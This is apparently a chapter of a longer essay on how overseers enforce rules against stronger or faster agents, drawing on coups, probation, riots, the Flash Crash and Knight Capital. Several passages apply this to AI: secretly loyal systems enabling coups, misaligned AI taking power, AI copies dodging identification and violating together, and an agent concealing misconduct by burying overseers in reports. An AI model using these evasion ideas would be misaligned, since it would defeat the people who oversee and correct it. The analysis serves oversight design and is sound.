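A general with 100,000 soldiers depends on their obedience, as a president does, and the rest of the army could easily defeat him. Rough parity therefore holds among the members of an army, even though it doesn't hold between the army and unarmed civilians. Comparing an armed military with an unarmed government misses this because it treats the army as one agent.

This explains why an officer can't take over a country alone, but not why armies obey civilians. Soldiers can unite behind an ambitious general as well as against him, and roughly half of coup attempts succeed. The outcome depends on what soldiers expect each other to do, as it does for the two groups of citizens in Weingast's model. An elected government has an advantage because everyone already expects everyone else to obey it. Norms, rival forces and dependence on civilians can strengthen that advantage,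 but none guarantees it.

The evidence supports the claim that a would-be ruler needs the cooperation of many people who could refuse, each of whom must worry about whether the others will refuse. This is narrower than the claim that parity makes armies trustworthy. In 2024, President Yoon of South Korea sent special forces to parliament. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he didn't do it. Yoon's plan failed partly because it depended on people like Kwak.

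### Replacing soldiers and officials with AI

Even dictators now need soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a small group might seize power and keep it without persuading many people to help.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could demand that military and government systems obey him personally, regardless of the law. The head of an AI company, or someone else with access to its development, could build in a *secret loyalty*, so that systems appear to serve the public while working for that person. Those systems might then help design their successors and pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons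 design and hacking, and use it to build their own forces or take control of the state's.

Suppose a ruler's plan fails if any of 20 commanders refuses an illegal order, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. Twenty units run by copies of the same AI model would tend to obey or refuse together, so the chance that all of them obey might be close to 80 percent. Human commanders don't decide independently either, but a ruler has to convince them that he will win, and they can talk to one another while he tries. Using copies of one model could also protect people, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every unit. Whether the copies help the ruler or protect people depends largely on who trains the model and who can change it.

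One difficulty for this scenario is that it requires physical work. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI and humanoid robots could eventually separate a country's military power from the size of its population. But he stresses that AI automates mental work, and he presents his worst case as a tail risk. Until robots can hold buildings, repair vehicles and guard prisoners, a ruler will need people to do so. Davidson and his co-authors reply that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Singh likewise argues that plotters need only enough force to convince everyone else that resistance is hopeless. This reply is persuasive about seizing power, but Kapp's four days in office suggest that keeping power would require replacing far more people.

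Generals and legislators might also refuse to buy weapons that obey one man, since they would be among his first victims. But the authors expect military competition to push governments into deploying such systems before anyone has checked them properly, and a secret loyalty would be hard to find even with careful checks. If several companies or countries had similar AI, the others could still oppose whoever used it for a coup. The danger is therefore greatest if one developer gets far ahead of the rest, which the authors think could happen once AI speeds up AI research. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so these judgements are forecasts.

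A reader of *AI-enabled coups* raised a different problem in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and couldn't easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could very easily take power for itself. That gives a sensible plotter a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't make everyone else safer if he goes ahead.

### Proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to instruct their models not to help with coups, and to let several independent groups test whether the models comply. They also want developers to check for secret loyalties, protect their systems against tampering and share powerful capabilities with more than one outside body, so that no small group has them to itself. They propose that governments have their armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough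 military AI to stage a coup. They advise against concentrating AI development in one national project unless it is necessary.

Using software from several suppliers is a form of counterbalancing, and it should avoid the resentment that Niger's front-line soldiers felt toward rival forces. The protection would be weaker than it looked if the suppliers trained their models in similar ways or if one official could give orders to all of them. It would also need people with the authority to inspect the systems and switch them off. A ruler has reason to accept such limits while he needs soldiers and officials who might refuse him, as a king accepts his lenders' terms before he has their money. Once machines can do the work of those soldiers and officials, he can dismiss the people who would have enforced the limits.

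## When violators outnumber the capacity to punish

People can escape punishment if there are enough of them, even without weapons, secrets or high office. Police can easily arrest any one looter but not a thousand at once, and the looters know it. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control for the US Justice Department, Mark Kleiman (2005) called this enforcement swamping and compared offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers.

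### How many violators are too many

Suppose the police can punish at most K people a day, and V people break a rule. If V is no larger than K, every violator can expect punishment. If V is larger and the police choose at random, each violator's risk is K/V. Violating then pays when the gain g is larger than the sanction S multiplied by K/V, which is the same as

V > K × S / g.

Suppose the police can punish 10 people in a group of 100, the sanction is 10, and the gain from a violation is 2. The threshold is then 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 violators.

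| Violators | Each one's risk | Expected sanction | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | No |
| 25 | 40% | 4 | No |
| 50 | 20% | 2 | Breaks even |
| 80 | 12.5% | 1.25 | Yes |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | Yes |

If everyone obeys, the first person to break the rule is certain to lose 10 for a gain of 2, so nobody breaks it. If everyone violates, anyone who starts obeying gives up 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1, so everyone keeps violating. Both situations are stable, even though the people, police and law are the same. The police punish nobody in the obedient group, but they punish ten people every day in the lawless group without changing anyone's behavior.

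In a group of 1,000, the threshold is still 50 violators, but that is now only 5 percent of the population. A one-day spike in violations could push the group past it. To keep the threshold at half the population, the police would need to be able to punish 100 people a day.

The formula assumes that everyone would break the rule if they gained from it. An earlier model by the political scientist Robert Huckfeldt, in *Noncompliance and the limits of coercion* (1989), includes people who would never break a particular law under normal circumstances. If 60 of the 100 are like that, there can be at most 40 violators, too few to swamp the police. But with the same proportion, the larger group still has 400 potential violators, eight times the threshold. Internalised restraint can therefore prevent swamping in a small group and fail to prevent it in a large one, even if people are equally law-abiding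 in both.

Huckfeldt also doubts that the capacity to punish stays fixed. In his model, a government responds to more lawbreaking with more coercion up to a saturation point, and then retreats. He mentions that police stopped enforcing marijuana laws at rock concerts after the mid-1960s. If such a retreat halved K to 5 in the example, the threshold would fall to 25, and mass violation would be even harder to reverse.

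### Putting violators in order

Kleiman gives the example of a car park for shoppers that 1,000 commuters use illegally. Parking legally would cost each of them 10 dollars a day. The fine is 30 dollars, but the only warden can write just 100 tickets a day, so each commuter's expected fine is 3 dollars a day. The threshold is 300 cars, at which the expected fine equals the price of parking legally.

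With four wardens, the risk rises to 40 percent and the expected fine to 12 dollars, so it no longer pays to park there. When the first 200 commuters stop parking there, the other 800 face a risk of 50 percent, which gives them a stronger reason to stop too. Once nearly everyone has stopped, one warden is enough and the other three can move to another car park. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect.

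Kleiman thinks ten wardens for a week might work better than four for several months, because people notice faster when a ticket becomes certain than when it only becomes more likely. At the old risk of 10 percent, a commuter would have a one in a thousand chance of getting tickets three days in a row, so after the third he should suspect that the risk has changed.

Most police forces can't multiply their staff by ten. They can instead use *dynamic concentration*, focusing on a few offenders until those offenders comply, then using the freed capacity on the next few. Kleiman explained the logic with a two-player example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of 10 dollars or risk a fine of 15 dollars, and the authorities can fine only one of them. If both violate, each expects to lose only 7.50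 dollars, so both do. But suppose the authorities announce that they will fine Al if both violate. Al then obeys, which leaves Bob as the only possible target, so Bob obeys too and the authorities don't have to fine anyone.

In the group of 100, the police could give everyone a number and announce that they will always punish the ten violators with the lowest numbers. The first ten people face certain punishment, so they obey. The next ten then face certain punishment if they violate, so they obey too, and so on to the end of the list. In principle this works just as well for 1,000 people, and even if the police can punish only one violator.

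Punishing violators in a set order can work worse than choosing them at random. If the ten people at the front are too reckless to be deterred, punishing them uses up the whole capacity every day, and everyone behind them can break the rules without risk. The police would do better to put such people at the back of the list or lock them up first.

People also have to know where they stand in the order. Kleiman has the warden start at the front of the car park every morning, which drivers can easily work out or read on a sign. He says a principle of concentration that people can't figure out is like a threat never delivered. He also warns against bluffing, because if an authority announces more punishment than it can carry out, people will be less likely to believe its next threat.

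Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, used game theory and computer simulations to compare concentrated with random punishment. Concentrating punishment tipped a group into obedience with less of it, especially if warnings came first. This worked without the simulated offenders having to reason their way down a list. *Crime - punishment simulator*, by the programmer samil, quotes the set-up of a similar simulation in Kleiman's later book. Each week some people on probation break a rule, and their officer can punish at most eight of them. Each person becomes more likely to break the rule again after getting away with it, and less likely after being punished.

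These results depend on punishment making people less likely to offend. If it doesn't, punishing one person frees no capacity to punish the next, however cleverly the police choose their targets.

### Probation in Hawaii and elsewhere

When Steven Alm became a felony trial judge in Honolulu, he found an overwhelmed probation system. He later told Congress that officers each supervised up to 180 offenders, who repeatedly used drugs and skipped appointments (Klingele 2015). Probationers often faced no consequence for a violation, but when they did, it was often a long prison sentence.

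In 2004 Alm started HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement) with 34 probationers. He warned them in open court that he would jail them for every violation, usually for a few days, and had them tested for drugs at random. As they began to comply, he added more people. Kleiman saw this as evidence that dynamic concentration could work.

Angela Hawken and Kleiman reported a randomised trial of HOPE in 2009. HOPE probationers had fewer violations and were less likely to go to prison than people on ordinary probation. Within a year, police had arrested 21 percent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 percent of the ordinary probation group. *Project HOPE* (2016) points out that sceptics would have expected closer supervision to send more people to prison.

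Other places copied the programme, and critics thought they were moving too fast. In a 2014 article in a journal published by the U.S. Courts, Stephanie Duriez, Francis Cullen and Sarah Manchak asked whether HOPE was creating "a false sense of hope". Kleiman, Kilmer and Daniel Fisher replied that swift and certain punishment was a general principle and HOPE was only one way of applying it.

Two trials supported the critics' doubts. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues tested HOPE with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and reported in 2016 that it made no significant difference to arrests overall. A trial in Delaware also found no benefit.

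One possible explanation is that ordinary probation in those places was less swamped than in Honolulu, leaving HOPE less to fix. Another is that Alm himself mattered, since he was unusually committed and told probationers he wanted them to succeed. Neither explanation supports the stronger claim that certain punishment reliably brings offenders under control. The arithmetic of swamping could still be right, but the replications cast doubt on whether offenders respond as the simulations assume.

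Police have also tried *focused deterrence*, in which they tell particular gangs or offenders what will happen if the violence continues. In Boston in the 1990s, they warned gangs that a shooting by one member would have consequences for the whole group. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 evaluations of these programmes, and 19 reported at least one notable reduction in crime. None of the 24 was a randomised trial, though, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. Programmes aimed at gangs had the largest effects and those aimed at drug markets had the smallest. Most programmes also offered jobs, treatment and appeals from respected neighbours, so their success can't be credited to concentrated enforcement alone.

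### The English riots of 2011

On August 4, 2011, police in London shot dead Mark Duggan. Two days later a peaceful protest turned into a riot, which spread across the city and then to Birmingham, Manchester and other places. According to *Anarchy in the UK* (Kawalerowicz and Biggs, 2015), the police lost control of parts of London for four days.

In Epstein's (2002) computer model of civil violence, a crowd helps protect each new member from arrest. If ten officers are guarding a bank, the first person to throw a rock faces all ten. Someone who arrives when 29 others are already throwing rocks faces one officer for every three rioters, and so may join in without being any angrier or braver than usual.

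The end of the rioting in London also fits the model. About 6,000 officers were on the streets on August 8, the worst night. The next night there were 16,000, and London was mostly quiet while rioting went on in Manchester and Birmingham. Police also began making immediate arrests instead of just dispersing crowds. The timing is only suggestive, because rioters may have been tired by then and many shops had closed early.

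The courts also expanded their capacity. Some magistrates' courts sat through the night to deal with the people the police were bringing in, and detectives spent months identifying others from security cameras. Jaitman and Machin (2014), in *Does tougher sentencing deter crime?*, report that police had arrested 4,600 people by September 2012, and that 2,250 had appeared in court. They give an estimate of 13,000 to 15,000 people involved, including spectators, so roughly a third were arrested and one in six went to court. These proportions are probably too low for London, because the arrests were for the London riots while the estimate seems to cover the whole country.

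The rioters overwhelmed the officers on the street, but they overwhelmed the detectives and courts far less. K depends on how long the authorities have to find people. A looter who thought only about the officers he could see would have badly underestimated his risk, because cameras recorded what he did. An agent that leaves no such record, or that nobody can find a month later, gets the full protection of the crowd.

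The courts also punished rioters more harshly than usual. Rioters were almost three times as likely to go straight into custody as similar people who had committed the same offences a year earlier. Those convicted received sentences about two months longer on average than the usual 13 months. Bell, Jaitman and Machin (2014), in *Crime deterrence*, found that the kinds of crime committed in the riots then fell across London for six months, even in areas without rioting.

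Locking up active offenders could explain part of this fall. But Jaitman and Machin found that other kinds of crime rose slightly, which suggests that some offenders switched to crimes that judges were not punishing more harshly. Extra police don't seem to explain the fall, because Braakmann found that crime fell considerably in the areas where people had rioted, with no change in police deployment in the months after.

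This looks like better evidence that severe sentences deter crime than Nagin found in other studies. It isn't conclusive, because the harsh sentences came with months of news about rioters whom the police had traced from camera footage. Londoners may have expected both a higher chance of being caught and a longer prison sentence. The fall in crime also provides little evidence about swamping, since it came after the crowds had gone home.

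### When reports swamp the reader

Overseers can also receive more reports than they can check. The "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described, in which citizens and interest groups report violations to Congress, works only if somebody has time to respond, and a large number of false reports can keep overseers from noticing a real violation.

Governments require banks to report transactions that look like money laundering, and fine them if they miss any. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007) that heavier fines can make these reports less useful. A bank that fears a large fine reports transactions it barely suspects. Investigators can't tell which reports the bank takes seriously, so they overlook useful ones.

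Suppose a bank has 10 transactions that each have a 50 percent chance of being money laundering, and 990 that each have a 1 percent chance. Each report costs the bank 5, and it pays a fine of 100 for any laundering it fails to report. It therefore reports only transactions with more than a 5 percent chance of being laundering, which are the first 10. Investigators have time for 10 reports, so they can expect to find five launderers.

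If the government raises the fine to 1,000, the bank reports every transaction with more than a 0.5 percent chance of being laundering, which means all 1,000. The reports now include about 15 cases of laundering instead of five. But investigators still have time for only 10 reports, so if they choose at random, they can expect to find only 0.15 cases.

Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. If each report cost the bank 50 instead of 5, the bank would again report only the 10 suspicious transactions, even with the larger fine. Banks could also rank their reports by how suspicious they are, but a bank that fears blame for a missed case has reason to mark everything urgent.

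Ferwerda, Deleanu and Unger (2019), in *Strategies to avoid blacklisting*, argue that governments have a similar incentive. An international body compares how many reports countries produce and can blacklist those it considers uncooperative. Because a true report may lose a bank a valuable client and a false one takes only some paperwork, countries in their model meet the target entirely with false reports. Actual numbers are hard to compare because countries define a report differently. In 2015 Britain recorded 381,882 reports of suspicious activity and Switzerland 2,367 reports of suspicious transactions, but these counts are a very poor measure of how much laundering took place in either country.

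AI has made plausible reports much easier to write. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who found security flaws in it. Their leader, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's submissions were worthless AI-generated text and only about 5 percent described real flaws. A submission that took minutes to generate could occupy several volunteers for hours. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

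Ending the rewards reduced the gain from sending junk, much as Takáts's fee would, but it also ended payment for people who found real flaws. Better AI wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a few volunteers don't have time to review a thousand accurate reports either. An agent that wanted to conceal something could exploit this by reporting its own conduct in such detail that nobody reached the important part.

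### Copies with a shared goal

Dynamic concentration works on people because each has a name, a place in the order of punishment, and something of their own to lose. An AI developer can run many copies of one model, and a copy may have none of these. What follows is an inference from Kleiman and Kilmer's model, not a finding about how AI systems behave.

A warden can recognise a car by its licence plate, and a probation officer sees the same people every month. But an AI copy that breaks a rule can shut down and resume work under another account. If overseers can't tell whether they have dealt with it before, they can't put it on a list, let alone keep it in a set position there.

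Announcing an order of punishment also works only if the people at the front care more about their own punishment than about the group's success. Suppose 100 people all violate and the police punish the first ten. Each of those ten gains 2 and loses 10, so each would rather have obeyed. If they obey, the next ten face the same choice, and so on until no one violates. But the group gains 200 and loses only 100 if everyone violates. If the violators are copies that care only about a shared goal, it makes no difference to them which ten are punished, and they will violate together whenever there are more than 50 of them, whatever order the police announce.

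People can sometimes do the same. The other 90 violators gain 180 in total, so they could pay the ten at the front a total of 80 to cover their losses and still come out ahead. Kleiman accepts that 1,000 commuters could overwhelm his warden again by all agreeing to park illegally on the same day, but he thinks offenders rarely coordinate like this. Copies of the same model tend to act alike, so they may not need to agree beforehand.

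Deleting a copy may also be little punishment if another copy can start from the same files and continue its work. When the punishment is smaller than the gain from a violation, even certain punishment doesn't deter, however few violators there are.

All this applies only to copies that are interchangeable. Agents with separate goals, or with memories and permissions they can't easily replace, would be more like commuters. Interchangeability could also help the overseers. They could treat all the copies as a single violator, as Boston's police did when they held a gang responsible for each of its members, and withdraw the whole model after catching just one copy breaking a serious rule.

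But they would also have to trace that copy back to its model, reach every computer that runs the model, and do without the work of all its other copies. The more work people have given the model, the more they lose by switching it off. The enforcement condition may then fail, even though everyone can see the violation and knows which model committed it.

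## When harm is done faster than overseers can respond

Detectives identified some of London's rioters months after the shops had burned. Late punishment can still discourage future riots, but to limit the damage, an overseer has to act while the harm is still happening.

Oversight lag, the time before an overseer can stop or reverse a harmful act, has four stages. Someone has to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out what is causing it (understanding), choose a response (decision) and carry it out (action). If the harm continues at a steady rate,

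damage ≈ rate of harm × (detection + understanding + decision + action).

Suppose faulty software costs a company 1,000 dollars a minute. The company takes 10 minutes to notice, 60 to find the cause, 40 to agree on a response and 10 to carry it out, so it loses 120,000 dollars. An alarm that cuts detection to 1 minute reduces the loss only to 111,000, because the other stages take as long as before. If the software then runs ten times faster and costs the company 10,000 dollars a minute, the company has to finish all four stages in 12 minutes to keep its loss at 120,000. To do that, people would have to find the cause and agree on a response much faster.

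If harm doubles every ten minutes, as it might while a computer virus spreads, the same alarm would prevent nearly half the damage. But if the harm is over in five minutes, cutting the lag from two hours to one prevents nothing.

Lag matters less when an overseer can undo the harm. If the company could recover 90 percent of its money afterwards, a two-hour lag would leave it no worse off than a 12-minute lag with no recovery. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment the next day, but a hospital can't reverse a death, so an overseer there has to act before the harm occurs.

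### The Flash Crash

Stock exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second, so researchers can compare the speed of a crash with the speed of the response. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies. The contract fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes and rose 6.4 percent in the next 23. Some shares moved much further. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from almost 40 dollars at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, and were back at almost 40 dollars by 2:50.

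The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs published preliminary findings twelve days after the market events of May 6, according to Schapiro and Gensler's *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). The full report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), took almost five months.

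MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official account. At 2:32, with prices already falling on worries about European debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, while the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

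High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them with one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. In the last 15 seconds of the fall, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices began to recover before any official could work out what was happening.

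After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those just before the crash. This reversed the most extreme losses, but someone who had sold at half price still bore the loss. The prospect of cancellation had also given firms a reason to stop trading during the crash. A firm that bought shares in one trade and sold them in another could be left with a large unwanted position if the exchanges cancelled only one of the two.

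### Ten years of argument about the cause

Researchers still disagree about the official account. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that keeps prices the same in different markets. Without it, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in a single market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged across markets were also the first to crash.

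In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with *spoofing*, or misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes the settlement, in which he admitted using spoof orders on the day of the crash and agreed to pay more than 38 million dollars. One of his programs had accounted for 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market.

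But he admitted only to contributing to an imbalance between buyers and sellers, not to causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin thought it highly unlikely that he caused it. His orders were well away from the current price, and they found that imbalances that far away had little or no effect on later prices. He also withdrew the program's orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Bloomberg News, *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing*, 2020).

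Even the benefit of the five-second halt is uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades arrived later and later during the crash, so traders were seeing old prices. The recovery began just after these reports started carrying a label that marked them as late. The label, the halt, or both may have reassured traders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The overseers of a fast system may have complete authority over it and still fail to stop it. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On August 1, 2012, its software began making trades that nobody wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what Knight's staff did.

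A technician had installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for a customer, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count and hadn't tested the program again. When 212 customer orders reached the program, it kept trading, making more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

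Every stage of the response went badly:

- **Detection.** Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old program before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff did notice a large position building up when trading began.
- **Understanding.** The position was in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.
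- **Decision.** Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system.
- **Action.** While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. Those servers then began running the old program too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but its systems did not enforce it. If they had automatically blocked further orders at that limit, the staff would have had time to find the cause.

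In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, neither admitting nor denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. It is hard to believe that a heavier one would have made the firm want more to avoid the accident, which it had no way to stop in time.

### Stops that nobody has to order

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that requires brokers to set *pre-trade limits*. Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's computers must block it if it exceeds a preset amount of money or looks like a mistake. The SEC first enforced the rule in its case against Knight.

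A *circuit breaker* halts trading for everyone when prices fall too far. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) gives their history. By 2010, trading stopped only after a fall of at least 10 percent, and prices fell about 9 percent in the Flash Crash. Even a 10 percent fall wouldn't have halted trading, because a fall of that size didn't trigger a halt after 2:30 p.m., and the fund's program started at 2:32.

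In 2012 the SEC approved new thresholds for halting share trading. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20 percent threshold applies.

The market reached the first threshold four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The times and closing prices come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

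| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

On March 16, trading halted one second after the market opened. The working group of exchanges, advised by large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked as designed and didn't appear to have done harm, but it found the evidence that they reduced volatility inconclusive.

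An approaching halt might also speed up selling, because traders who fear being unable to sell during the halt have a reason to sell before it. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold, which economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and three other economists, shows in a mathematical model how a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

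In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after 7 percent. On January 7, shares fell 5 percent soon after the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent in about two minutes, and regulators suspended the system that evening. Similarly, in New York in October 1997, trading stopped for half an hour after shares fell 4.5 percent, and prices then dropped to the next threshold at about 7 percent.

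Both markets were already falling for other reasons, so these cases don't prove that the thresholds attracted sellers. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders in March 2020 tended to do the opposite, holding back from aggressive selling just before a halt. The distance to the next threshold may explain the difference. It was 6 percentage points in 2020, but only 2 in China and about 2.5 in 1997, so traders in the earlier cases had more reason to rush to sell.

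### Sixty days to end a war

Congress tried to create an automatic stop for wars with the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends American forces into hostilities without congressional approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, unless Congress has by then declared war or authorised the operation. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to leave safely. The law shortens the decision stage by making withdrawal the default when Congress can't agree.

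This 60-day limit isn't enforced automatically, though, and the president's own lawyers advise on whether the 60 days have started. In 2011 American forces bombed Libya for well over 60 days. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, argued that the operation didn't amount to "hostilities", because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. In 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about missile strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. Critics reply that killing people with missiles is plainly hostile, and that the House committee behind the 1973 law chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict".

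Presidents of both parties have also claimed that their constitutional role as commander in chief lets them order limited operations without Congress's approval. Some have called the 60-day limit unconstitutional. Defenders of the limit answer that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Courts have generally avoided the question. When ten members of the House sued over Libya, a judge dismissed the case because he found they had no standing.

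The War Powers Resolution's deadlines can't do much to limit a short operation, even if everyone accepts that they apply. In June 2025 American bombers struck three nuclear sites in Iran in a single night, and President Trump reported the strikes to Congress within the required 48 hours. The operation was already over by then, so Congress could not stop it.

### Agencies dismantled before judges ruled

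On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. Within weeks officials had closed the headquarters of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most of that aid, and put most of its staff on leave. On February 13 Judge Amir Ali temporarily blocked the blanket freeze. Officials then reviewed individual contracts and grants, and less than two weeks after the ruling said they were ending more than 90 percent of them. In March Ali ordered the government to pay for work already done, but he didn't restore the cancelled contracts.

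Another judge, Theodore Chuang, ruled on March 18 that the shutdown of USAID was probably unconstitutional. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. On July 1 USAID stopped running aid programmes, while the lawsuits continued.

The plaintiffs argued that Congress had created the agency by law and funded it, so only Congress could close it or decide not to spend the money. The administration said the president had wide authority over foreign affairs and that officials could cut staff and cancel contracts. It also argued that the plaintiffs were in the wrong courts, because employees should go to personnel boards and contractors should sue for money in a court that hears contract claims. In August an appeals court ruled 2 to 1 that aid groups couldn't sue over the withheld money in the way they had.

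Each side also warned of irreversible harm. Aid groups said they were dismissing staff and closing clinics, and that winning later wouldn't restore them. The administration said it had exempted life-saving aid, and replied that it would probably never recover money it paid out by mistake. The Supreme Court accepted that argument 5 to 4 in an April case about education grants.

In March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board and nearly all the staff of the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded to help resolve conflicts abroad. The administration argued that the president could dismiss the board because the institute exercised executive power. In May Judge Beryl Howell disagreed and declared the takeover void, but by then officials had transferred the institute's headquarters to another agency. An appeals court suspended her ruling in June.

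A judge can issue a temporary restraining order that halts a disputed action within hours, before deciding who is right. But someone has to sue and persuade the judge, and a mistaken order can block an elected government's lawful policy for weeks or months.

### What slow overseers can do, and what it costs

An overseer slower than the agent can still keep control if it can require approval in advance, set an automatic stop, or undo what the agent has done.

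With advance approval, the overseer detects and understands a problem and decides what to do before the agent acts, so no harm happens while the overseer thinks. But harmless acts have to wait too. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each needs 10 minutes of review, the overseer needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. With fewer people, it must slow the agent down or approve actions without reading them properly. It makes more sense to review only the acts that could do serious or irreversible harm, provided someone can identify them beforehand. The SEC thought a simple second check of Knight's new code could have prevented the whole accident, and that would have meant reviewing one installation instead of millions of orders.

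An automatic stop needs no judgement when it operates, but someone has to choose a measurable trigger in advance. A low threshold interrupts people who are doing nothing wrong, and a high one misses harm just below it, as in the 2010 Flash Crash. Stopping also has to be safe. During the crash, many firms' trading systems paused automatically, which protected each firm but left the market with fewer buyers. The stop may also never operate if the agent can decide what counts as reaching the trigger, as presidents have done with "hostilities".

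An agent can work at full speed if its actions can be reversed, but other people then can't rely on what it has done until the deadline for reversing it has passed. Reversal also requires good records and someone to bear the loss. After Knight's accident, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Cancelling the rest would have taken money from people who had traded in good faith, so the exchanges held Knight to trades it had never meant to make.

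## Which sources of trust need superior force and which do not

Requiring approval in advance can restrain an agent that is faster than its overseers, but not one that can force them to approve. A bank clerk who needs a manager's key can't open the vault alone, however fast he works, but a robber with a gun can make the manager open it. Most other ways of making a strong party trustworthy also depend on something the weaker side must still have. One can identify it by asking whether the mechanism would still work if the strong party could take whatever it wanted and knew it.

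Force here means the ability to hurt, confine or stop the strong party against its will. Prison uses force directly. A lease relies on it indirectly, since most tenants pay without ever meeting a bailiff, but fewer might pay if there were no bailiffs. A parent's love for a baby does not depend on force.

| Mechanism | What the weaker side must still have | Role of force | If the strong party could take what it wants |
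|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | A coalition able and willing to hurt the strong party | Direct | Fails |
| Bonds and hostages | Something the strong party values, in custody it can't break | Background | Fails |
| Advance approval and divided control | A key the strong party can't copy, steal or extort | Background | Fails |
| Exclusion and choice of partners | An outside option, and others who will also refuse | Background, if the strong party might seize what they withhold | Holds only for what it can't seize |
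| Reputation | Independent observers whose opinion matters to the strong party | Background, if it might silence them | Holds only while it wants their good opinion |
| Mutual dependence | Something the strong party can't seize or replace | None | Holds until it finds a substitute |
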